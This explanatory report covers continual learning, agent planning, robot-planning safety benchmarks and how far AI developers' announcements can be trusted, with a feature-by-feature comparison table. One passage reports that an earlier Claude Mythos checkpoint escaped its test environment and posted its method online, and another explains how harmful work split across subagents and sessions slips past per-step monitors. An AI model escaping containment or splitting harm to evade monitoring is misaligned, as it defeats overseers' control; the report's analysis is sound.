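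The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its knowledge across many shared weights, so training on new material can overwrite old abilities. One common remedy is rehearsal, in which engineers mix old examples into the new training data. *CLaaS* (2026) applies a version of this to models in use, replaying experiences the system has collected since its release.

The other remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. If a layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights *W*, engineers replace it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096. They train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many. Restricting the change this way disturbs old knowledge less, but it also limits how much the model can learn.

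*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined the simplest case by training Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another, and checking after later updates whether the models could still use the earlier ones. The models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it, and later training made them forget earlier facts. Some of the forgotten facts still affected the probabilities the models assigned to words. A model may therefore still contain a fact that it no longer applies, which makes it harder to test whether the model has forgotten it.

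Researchers disagree about whether developers need to change a model's weights at all for it to keep learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that larger versions of existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks a system would have to collect its own training data from new experience and absorb it without losing old knowledge, which nobody has demonstrated. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives some support to each side. Compressing the context made models more efficient but hardly improved their ability to learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. The paper concludes that some changes in a model's environment call for new weights and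 others for better notes.

Continual learning would also undermine testing before release. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at the Davos meeting in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification" and considers it a greater drawback than the computing time. A released model's benchmark results, red-team reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. After an update, somebody has to repeat the tests or argue that the change was too small to matter. If every customer's copy learns separately, there may soon be thousands of versions that nobody has examined.

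A milder form of the problem already exists. An agent with frozen weights and a year of notes can act differently from the same agent on its first day, and developers mostly test the first-day version. An investigator can at least delete the notes and rerun the task to see whether they caused the difference, whereas removing one lesson from a set of weights is much harder.

### What has shipped and what is still a promise

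Million-token context windows, context editing, memory files and ChatGPT's automatic memory have all been released. OpenAI introduced automatic memory in stages, starting with paying users in the United States. The notes in Codex were an experimental option when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to make them the default for Astra "in the coming weeks".

Memory was also part of the advance publicity for GPT-6. AI News' *Sam Altman Teases GPT-6, Says “People Want Memory”* reported that OpenAI's chief executive had named memory as one of the company's priorities. The largest recent change to ChatGPT's memory arrived as a product feature in June 2026, three months before GPT-6 Astra. A company can therefore deliver the memory it promised for a model through the surrounding software, before the model is released.

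Work on models that keep learning by updating their weights has so far produced forecasts and research prototypes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But the launch posts for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra describe better use of notes and long contexts, and neither mentions weights that change during use. Google has published two research designs, Titans and Nested Learning, in which part of the network keeps updating. The test model for Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, and its lead author doubted that the method was enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram wants to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

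*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly think, and points out that much alignment research assumes that weights are frozen. Judging by the 2026 launches, "memory" in an announcement probably means notes and retrieval unless the developer says otherwise.

### How a model plans

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. For example, an agent might have to plan how to move a company's customer records into a new database. Language models have no separate planning component, and developers get them to plan in four main ways, which they often combine.

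The simplest method is written reasoning. Before it acts, the model writes out the steps of the job: make a backup, compare the two formats, convert a sample, check it, convert the rest. This text joins the sequence of tokens the model is processing, so the model can use it to choose its next action, much as a person uses notes when working through a problem. The plan can still contain a false assumption, which the model may then build on.

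In search, the software has the model propose several next steps, scores each and pursues the most promising. The number of possible plans grows very fast with each step, so three options at each of ten steps give 3^10, or 59,049, sequences. If the software keeps only the best three partial plans at each step, it has to score just 84 candidates (three at first, then nine at each of the other nine steps), but it may discard a plan that starts badly and ends well. Search also requires a way to try a step without consequences. An agent can convert a copy of the database and throw it away, but it can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

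Reinforcement learning makes the model itself better at long tasks. A task of 200 steps may yield a single score at the end, so the training algorithm has no direct evidence of which steps were good. One solution is to run the same task several times and compare the scores. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above average, so the algorithm makes their actions more likely. The six failures are 0.25 below, so it makes theirs less likely. Useless steps in a successful attempt get the same credit as the decisive ones, and only many repetitions average this out. When all eight attempts fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from comparing them, which is one reason developers need practice tasks that range from easy to hard.

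In the fourth method, a lead agent assigns parts of the job to subagents, each with its own context window, and receives short reports. Ten subagents with 100,000 tokens each create a tenth as many token pairs for attention to process as one agent with a million. But short reports can omit information, just as compaction can, and two subagents may make incompatible assumptions. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5 is better than its predecessors at delegating to subagents without being told to, and at checking its own work. The company advised developers to remove old verification prompts because they make the model check too much.

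### Reliability over many steps

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it about 90% of the time. A difference that is very hard to detect when testing single steps therefore determines whether an agent is usable for long tasks.

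This calculation shows why small improvements can suddenly make an agent useful, but it is a poor forecast because it assumes that errors are never repaired. A programmer can make many errors in an afternoon and still deliver working code by fixing them. Let *c* be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs. The chance of an uncorrected error per step is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* at 99%, an agent that repairs half its errors finishes 61% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it finishes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

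The value of *c* depends heavily on the task. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that its newest Claude model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the proof so that a computer can check every step. In such work the checker rejects an invalid step at once, and the model can try again. A model writing a legal memo gets no such signal, and a payment cannot be repaired once it is sent. Recovery is also not automatic, since the agents in Claw-Eval became less consistent when their tools failed at random.

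Errors are also not independent. If an agent misreads the instructions in one task out of ten and otherwise works perfectly, it succeeds 90% of the time whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000. Checking its own work may not help, because it will probably judge the result by the same misreading. Evaluators therefore measure reliability better by testing whole tasks than by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is based on whole tasks.

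### Plans that succeed and do harm

An agent can also complete every step and still cause damage. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 robot planning tasks. The tasks come from household robot benchmarks, a database of social norms and US hospital injury records.

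In one example, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. A model can plan to leave it on the table, which achieves the goal in the fewest steps, or to open a drawer, put the knife inside and close it. The model receives a formal description of the available actions and the situation, including that the child is near the table, but no list of dangers. A program then executes the plan in a symbolic world and adds to a counter whenever an action meets a danger condition hidden from the model. A plan counts as safe only if it reaches the goal with the counter at zero. Because the rules are explicit, the same plan always gets the same verdict, whereas an AI judge's verdict can vary.

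Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on the 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found hardest. Five models produced working plans for more than 90% of the tasks, but the share of those plans that were safe ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to find a working plan in only 0.4% of tasks, yet more than 28% of its plans were dangerous.

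The experiment also separated planning from avoiding danger. To score a model that plans badly, the program pretended that each impossible action could go ahead and recorded whether the plan would have caused harm. Zhang and colleagues call the share of harmless plans "safety intention". They found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is very nearly

safe completion = planning ability × safety intention.

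Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in planning ability but only 4.5 points in safety intention. From the Llama model with 3 billion weights to the one with 405 billion, planning ability rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%. By the formula, safe completion rises from 0.2% to about 27%, and it would have reached about 22% even if safety intention had not improved. A developer who reported only safe completions could present this as a large gain in safety, although most of it comes from the model producing more plans that work.

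Written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's planning score by 47.8 points, to 99.3%, but lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by 9.2 and 21.8 points. Three closed models that use reasoning reached 71% to 81% on safety intention, and no other model exceeded 57%. Since open reasoning models were also in the lower group, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the three closed models were trained differently, but the companies do not describe their training in enough detail to confirm this.

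Irrelevant options, which are common in real homes and offices, made plans less safe. When the experimenters added 2 to 64 useless actions to 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its rate of safe completion fell by 22.9 points.

All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the failure rates are higher than they would be on the whole benchmark because hard tasks were selected. The name "safety intention" also overstates what the score measures, since it depends only on what the plan does. A model that overlooks the child gets the same score as one that notices the child but still leaves the knife on the table. This difference matters for fixing the problem, because in SayDo, models had flagged the hazard in most unsafe episodes.

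### Harm spread over harmless-looking steps

Each danger in DESPITE arises from a particular action in a particular situation. In longer tasks, the harm may lie only in the combination of steps. An agent might look up who approves payments at a company, find out when that person is on holiday, collect the director's emails and draft an urgent request in the same style. Each step has innocent uses, but together they prepare a fraud. If a lead agent gives each step to a different subagent, no subagent has the whole sequence in its context window. With memory, an agent can also carry out the steps weeks apart.

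Judging every step more strictly interrupts a lot of harmless work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt 63% of harmless 100-step tasks at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A developer who loosens the monitor to avoid this will miss more of the real cases. Evaluators instead have to collect the actions of all the agents and sessions involved and judge the whole sequence, which takes far longer than grading an answer. Outside testers usually get only a few days or weeks with an unreleased model, which leaves little time for testing long tasks.

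## What can be inferred from an announcement?

Until outside testers have had time to examine a new model, its developer knows far more about it than anyone else does. The developer also usually has something to sell, but its announcement is still evidence. How much the announcement should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely the developer would be to make the same statement if it were false.

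### Updating on an announcement

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers are working on 100 features, such as live video or better memory, and 40 of them will ship within a year. The developers announce 90% of the features that will ship and 30% of those that won't. That makes 36 announced features that ship and 18 that don't, so

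P(ships | announced) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 67%.

The announcement raises the chance from 40% to 67%. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two announcement rates (90% to 30%), which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, here from 2:3 to 2:1.

Now suppose that announcing a feature takes only a sentence in a keynote speech, and nobody checks a year later whether it shipped. Developers might then announce 85% of the features that won't ship, which gives 51 announced failures alongside the 36 successes. An announced feature would have a 36 in 87 chance of shipping, or 41%, so an outsider would learn almost nothing from the announcement. If developers instead had to show a working system to outsiders first, they might announce only 5% of the features that won't ship. An announced feature would then have a 36 in 39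 chance of shipping, or 92%.

A feature is less likely to ship if its developer hasn't announced it. In the original example, developers leave 46 features unannounced, and only 4 of them (9%) ship. When developers have little to lose by announcing, 4 of the 13 unannounced features (31%) ship, so the lack of an announcement is also weaker evidence that a feature won't ship.

Outsiders don't know these rates for AI developers, so they have to estimate them from a company's record, its reasons for announcing early and the consequences it would face for a false statement.

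### Why companies announce early

Economists were studying early product announcements long before today's AI companies existed, partly because of a lawsuit. In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers well before they were available, and the US Department of Justice later accused it of using announcements to harm competitors. *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) quotes a defence of IBM by Fisher and colleagues (1983), who argued that truthful advance information helps competition and that a company caught lying would lose its reputation and sales.

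Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that even a truthful announcement can do harm. They studied products that become more useful as more people own compatible ones. If some buyers wait for a new product, the old one's network stops growing, and the new one may win because of the timing of the announcement, leaving people who bought the old one stranded. Users may also stay with an inferior product because the first to switch suffer most from incompatibility. Farrell and Saloner therefore found no general answer to whether early announcements help or harm buyers overall. Choi and colleagues report that Dranove and Gandal (2003) found that the announcement of DIVX, a video disc format, slowed the adoption of its rival, DVD.

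A company may also announce a product to discourage rivals. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) modelled "vaporware", meaning products that arrive very late or never, as a signal that dissuades competitors from developing their own version. Of 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995, they found that 47% were more than three months late. Lateness doesn't prove deceit, since programmers are bad at estimating how long their work will take. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* likewise concludes that an established company may announce untruthfully to keep others out. However, Gerlach (2004) showed that a newcomer may keep its product secret because an early announcement would give the established company time to cut its prices.

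Announcements can also attract investors and staff. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not react to bluffs. Investors are much worse at judging how good the product will be. According to Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017), their reactions to early announcements of 208 vehicles correctly predicted later performance 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. OpenAI ended its announcement of the text generator GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), by saying that it was hiring.

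### When customers can believe a promise

Choi and colleagues asked whether customers can learn anything from a promise that costs a company nothing to make. In their model, a customer can buy an existing product now or wait one period for a new one whose quality only the company knows. Let *w* be the value of using the existing product for one period, and ∆ the extra value a customer gets when another customer uses the same product. If the new product is only slightly better, a customer who bought the old one gets 2*w* + ∆ over the two periods. The company charges for the full value of the improvement, so a customer who waited gets *w* + ∆, which is *w* less.

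A company gains whenever customers wait for its product, so it will promise high quality whether or not the promise is true. If it deals with those customers only once, the promise carries no information. A second product cycle changes this, because customers who have caught a company lying may not wait the next time. Losing their trust does the most harm to a company that is likely to have a strong product in the next cycle. Choi and colleagues found that more innovative companies can therefore end up admitting that a product is poor while less innovative ones lie. Customers then learn something from an announcement even if they can't tell which kind of company made it.

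The result applies only partly to AI. It assumes that a customer who buys now cannot switch later, but many AI users pay by the month or by the token and can use today's model while they wait for the promised one. The assumption fits better for a business that signs a long contract or builds its records and tools around one provider. Deterring rivals also seems a weaker motive in AI, because announcing that a method works can encourage other laboratories to copy it. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

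Reputation should matter more in AI than in the model, since leading developers release several AI models a year and customers can soon test most claims. It matters less to a company that expects a large one-off gain, such as a stock market listing, before customers find out whether its claims are true. In the model, such a company puts little weight on the second cycle.

### What can change before release

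Even an honest announcement may describe a system that customers never get. The released system can differ from the announced one in at least eight ways, and readers can ask a question about each.

| What may differ | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Did the company test the version it will release, or another one? |
| Computing budget per question | How much computation did each answer take, and can users choose that setting? |
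| Scaffold | Which tools, memory and instructions did the model have, and will users have them? |
| Number of attempts | How often did the model try, and how did the company choose which answer to count? |
| Safeguards | Did the test include the refusals and filters that users will meet? |
| Price | What would the same result cost a customer? |
| Enabled modalities | Which inputs and outputs will work on the first day, and in which countries? |
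| Date | Does the company name a day, and for which users? |

Reports of bad behavior, like reports of good results, may apply only to the checkpoint that was tested. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic reported that the final version misbehaved less often than its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who knew only about the escape could therefore have misjudged the model that Anthropic's partners received.

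A weak system can look strong if its developer publishes only the best of several attempts. OpenAI chose its published GPT-2 samples by hand and acknowledged that it took "a few tries to get a good sample". On familiar topics, about half the samples were reasonable. At that rate, if attempts are independent, three tries give at least one reasonable sample 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5% of the time. OpenAI disclosed the selection and the success rate, but someone who saw only the published samples could not have worked out either.

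When a company announces a model, it often hasn't decided on the safeguards or the price. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model before making Mythos-class models widely available, so safeguards on the general version might block the tasks that made the preview famous. Partners who had used up their free credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a job with two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $75.

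### An invented announcement

Suppose a company called Larkfield announces that its next model "solves 92% of the tasks on a hard programming test, understands video and will reach customers this autumn". In a footnote, Larkfield adds that the model made five attempts at each task at its highest effort setting, and that a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

The footnote is consistent with a wide range of success rates on a single attempt. If every task is equally hard and attempts are independent, the rate *p* satisfies 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.92, so *p* ≈ 40%. If the model always solves 92% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the rate is 92%. Any mixture of easier and harder tasks gives a rate between these limits.

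The difference matters a great deal to someone who has to check each answer by hand. It may not matter to a programmer whose automatic tests can pick out the working attempt, although five attempts cost five times as much as one.

Larkfield has not disclosed the checkpoint, the scaffold or the price. The model's safeguards would probably make little difference to ordinary programming, but they could lower the score if the tasks involved security flaws. "Understands video" could mean only that the model can handle a two-minute clip without sound, and the company has not promised that the feature will work at launch. Larkfield could meet its promised date by giving ten selected customers access on the last day of November.

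A reader can reasonably conclude that some version of the model solves most of these tasks when given several attempts. Customers could later expose an invented score, so the likelihood ratio for the reported score is fairly high. The remarks about video and the date are so vague that Larkfield could have made them about almost any model.

### Are warnings of danger marketing?

Some announcements warn of the damage a model might do. Critics suspect that these warnings are advertising, because a product that could endanger the world must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. Serazio (2026), who studies media and culture, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can work as a sales pitch even if it is sincere and no one intends it as one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are considering stock market listings at enormous valuations, and investors paying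 that much want an extraordinary technology.

Other critics point to different benefits. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the two companies' warnings let them influence the rules for their own industry shortly before those listings. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracts from existing risks, such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

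Alexander (2026) argues against all of these explanations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, runs an AI company and isn't worried, so running one does not always lead people to warn of the danger.

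This is good evidence that many people who warn about AI in general believe what they say. People inside the companies appear to share the concern privately. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely. But sincere people can overestimate their own product, and a general fear of AI doesn't establish that a particular model is dangerous.

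A warning from a company with a commercial motive is weaker evidence of danger, but it is still evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter of new models are dangerous in some specific way. A company with nothing to gain issues warnings for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 25% to 73%. A company that profits from alarm issues warnings for 95% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones, so its warning raises the chance only to 39%.

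In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recommends that people "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. This advice would be right if companies warned about harmless models as often as dangerous ones. That is a strong assumption for companies that give something up to back their warnings.

Delay can be such a cost, because competitors overtake a model within months and a company that holds back a finished one may never recover the lost sales. The cost is smaller if the company is short of chips and might not have been able to serve many customers anyway, or if it charges selected partners for a preview. If the publicity also raises the company's valuation, as the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests it did for Anthropic after the Mythos announcement, the gain may even offset the lost sales.

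Legal risk also discourages false announcements, but more for some claims than for others. A company that invents a test result may face lawsuits from investors or customers. The law does little to discourage exaggerated warnings that a company "cannot rule out" a danger, because such statements are almost impossible to prove false. However, if the model later causes harm, a company that gave such a warning will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

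### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

The oldest well-known case, GPT-2, is now old enough to check. OpenAI announced the language model on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on eight million web pages. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse and spam. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing.

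In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger versions so that people could study the effects of each. By its later count, the February version had 124 million weights, the May version 355 million, the August version 774 million and the November version 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, says the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

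Opinion was divided from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make. Others called it a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose institute took a similar approach with its own text generator, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The engineer Chip Huyen thought the delay achieved little because the work was easy to replicate.

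Research during those nine months supported part of the warning. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full version in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of it. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 for the version already public. Other groups had also released larger models in the meantime.

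OpenAI's description of what GPT-2 could do was therefore accurate, but the harm it feared did not appear within nine months. The caution may still have been useful, because OpenAI admitted that it could not see every threat, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had published everything in February. Withholding the model was fairly weak evidence that OpenAI was sincere, since it was not yet selling access to its models and gave up little revenue. The post's longer-range forecasts held up well. OpenAI predicted that more computation and data would improve performance, and that systems like GPT-2 would lead to writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents.

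Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* treats GPT-2 as the start of a routine of "scare, hype, release" that some of the same people later repeated at Anthropic. The sequence is real, but it doesn't establish the motive, because a company that honestly needed a few months to study a model or build safeguards would also warn, attract attention and then release. The two explanations differ in whether the company learned or changed anything important during the delay. During GPT-2's delay, OpenAI learned something about misuse and detection, but in November it released the same model it had withheld in February.

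According to The Decoder, developers settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Staged release did not become the industry standard. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a later attempt at gradual release by Stability AI. In 2022 the company offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

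## How closely have released systems matched their announcements?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the same model in November, so anyone could compare it with the company's description. Later announcements are harder to judge, because developers kept changing the model or described features that were not ready. An announcement can be wrong about whether something will ship, when, or how well it will work, and a company can get one of these right and another badly wrong.

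The table applies this scheme to thirteen promises made between 2023 and 2025. When only part of what was promised shipped at first, the delay is measured to the release of the first substantial part.

| Announced | Promise | What shipped | Delay | What was missing or different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Image input, no date | In ChatGPT for subscribers, from 25 September 2023 | 6 months | Text worked from the first day |
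| Gemini, 10 May 2023 | Multimodal design | Image input for developers, 13 December 2023 | 7 months | Audio input and image output came later |
| Gemini, 10 May 2023 | Efficient tool use | Tool calls for developers, 13 December 2023 | 7 months | "Efficient" had no measure |
| Gemini, 10 May 2023 | Memory, as a future innovation | Million-token context window, February 2024; saved facts, November 2024 | 9 and 18 months | Use does not change the weights |
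| Gemini, 10 May 2023 | Planning, as a future innovation | Deep Research, December 2024 | 19 months | Very weak in unfamiliar games until 2026 |
| Gemini video, 6 December 2023 | Live conversation about what a camera sees (implied) | Test version for developers, December 2024 | 12 months | The video was not live |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | New voice mode, first tests within weeks | Small test, 30 July; most subscribers, late September 2024 | 11 weeks and 4 months | Live video came in December |
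| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Image output, no date | In ChatGPT, 25 March 2025 | 10 months | Little beyond the delay |
| Project Astra, 14 May 2024 | Some of its abilities in Google products in 2024 | Camera and screen sharing in the Gemini app, from March 2025 | 10 months | Missed the deadline by about three months |
| Siri, 10 June 2024 | Answers from personal data and actions across apps, within about a year | Nothing by January 2026 | More than 19 months | The whole feature |
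| OpenAI's o3, 20 December 2024 | Record scores in reasoning and mathematics | A different o3, 16 April 2025 | 4 months | Much lower scores on two tests |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 5 April 2025 | A very large model, still in training | Nothing by the end of 2025 | None to measure | The whole model |
| OpenAI's research intern, 28 October 2025 | An automated assistant by September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September 2026 | On time | OpenAI judged its own result |

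Eleven of the thirteen promises led to something that people could use or that the company used itself. But the company met only one of its four deadlines, the one for the research intern.

### The four Gemini goals

In May 2023, Google described multimodality and tool use as already part of Gemini, and memory and planning as things its design might later allow. This distinction helped predict which features would arrive first. Customers had multimodality and tool use within seven months, while memory and planning took between nine months and more than three years, depending on what counts as memory or planning.

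Google kept its promise of multimodality in stages. At the launch in December, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google still planned to "expand to different modalities" in its chatbot Bard. Developers could send images to Gemini Pro a week later and audio the following April. Image output took longest, and became a mass product only in August 2025 with the image model nicknamed Nano Banana. AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (2026) describes a talk in which Patrick Löber of Google DeepMind showed how to build an agent that understands mixed sources and chooses tools to produce pictures and speech. Such an agent handles many kinds of input and output, though not necessarily with a single model.

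Tool use is the easiest of Google's goals for Gemini to mark as met. From 13 December 2023, developers could define tools for Gemini Pro to call, and Google later added built-in search, code execution and support for the Model Context Protocol. But Google had promised that Gemini would be "highly efficient" at tool use without defining that with a figure, so almost any working feature would have satisfied the promise.

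Memory came in two forms. Gemini 1.5, announced in February 2024, could take in a million tokens, and in November 2024 the Gemini app began saving facts about subscribers at their request. Google had never specified what it meant by memory. Both forms fit the term if it means keeping more information available to the model, but not if it means learning from experience.

Of the four, planning is the hardest to put a date on. In its launch post of December 2023, Google said Gemini Pro would bring more advanced planning to Bard, but a few paragraphs later it listed planning among the advances still to come. A year later Google released Deep Research, which draws up a plan for a research question, lets the user change it and then searches the web step by step. Deep Research does plan, but in a familiar kind of task with a fixed routine.

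ARC-AGI-3, a stricter test, puts a model into small games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim before it can plan its moves. R&D World reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored close to zero when the test came out in March 2026, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list kept by the foundation behind the test, gives 35.00% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. By this measure, the planning that Google mentioned in 2023 arrived about 41 months later, with most of the gain coming between September and October.

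Some of that jump may come from the scaffold, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on the same test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's own scaffold even with reasoning set to "none", far more than it scored using the standard scaffold at maximum effort. Many people compared Astra's best result, 99.9%, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard scaffold. Google's near-perfect scores show that a system built on Gemini 4 can plan in these games, but not how much of that ability comes from the model.

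### The Gemini video

Google published Gemini's test scores on 6 December 2023, along with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In the video, a person draws a wavy line that becomes a duck, hides a coin and makes hand gestures, while a synthetic voice comments on each action as it happens. Viewers naturally took this for a live conversation with a model that could see and hear.

Google had given Gemini still images and typed prompts, and the model had answered in text. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a Google blog post from the same day, showed some of the inputs. Given a picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. Given two extended fingers, it identified the number two. It named the game only when it received the pictures of rock, paper and scissors together, with the question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game". *Google's Multimodal Challenger*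 noted that the video left out some of the prompts, so viewers could not tell how much help the model had needed.

Five days later Sissie Hsiao, then head of Bard, defended the video at a conference, saying that it was "completely real" and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The individual answers were real, but the editing changed the claim, because recognising a game from three selected pictures and a hint is much easier than following a hand in live video. The Decoder had reported on 8 December that the video left even Google employees unsure what the model could do. In an update to the article, it accepted that Gemini had the underlying abilities but added that GPT-4 had already shown them.

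The video was therefore misleading about speed, sound and how much help the model had, but roughly right about how the technology would develop. A year later, in December 2024, developers could try live audio and video with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on the knowledge test MMLU also depended on how the test was run. Its 90.0% score came from a method in which the model reasoned through each question 32 times and gave the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. With the usual method, which shows the model five worked examples and takes one answer, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google's technical report gave both results, but the launch post mentioned only a "new benchmark approach" that let the model think more carefully, so most readers would not have known that the ranking depended on it.

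### Features that worked but came late

OpenAI released some features of GPT-4 and GPT-4o late, but they did what the company had shown. GPT-4 was on sale as a text model the day OpenAI announced it, but only one partner, an app that helps blind people, could test its image input, and subscribers waited six months for it. OpenAI attributed part of the delay to safety work. Unlike a text model, a model that reads photos might identify strangers, for instance.

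In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o holding a spoken conversation, with interruptions, laughter and changes of tone. It promised a first test among paying users within weeks. In June it postponed the test by a month, saying it needed to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and to prepare for millions of users. A small group got the feature on 30 July, and most subscribers got it in late September. A customer who subscribed in May to use the feature and got it in late September paid four monthly fees while waiting.

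The same announcement included pictures made by GPT-4o itself, with legible text and characters that kept their appearance from one image to the next. OpenAI did not offer image output to the public until March 2025. The two delays suggest allowing much more time for a feature demonstrated without a release date than for one with a date, since a company that names no date may not yet know how to turn the feature into a product.

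Google showed Project Astra the day after OpenAI showed GPT-4o. The prototype used a phone's camera to view a room, explained code on a screen and told the user where they had left a pair of glasses. Google said that some of these abilities would reach its products later in 2024. Gemini Live, then voice-only, launched in August, but subscribers couldn't share their camera view with it until March 2025, and free users couldn't until that spring. Project Astra was never a product with its own release date, so it is fairer to judge the announcement by whether its abilities appeared in other products. The main ones did, a few months later than Google had said they would.

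### Siri and Behemoth

Apple fell further short of its announcement. In June 2024 the company showed a new Siri that could answer "When is my mom's flight landing?" by finding the flight in the user's messages and looking up its current arrival time. Siri was also supposed to understand what was on the screen and act in several apps. Apple advertised the feature while selling the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it said the work would take longer than expected and withdrew an advertisement.

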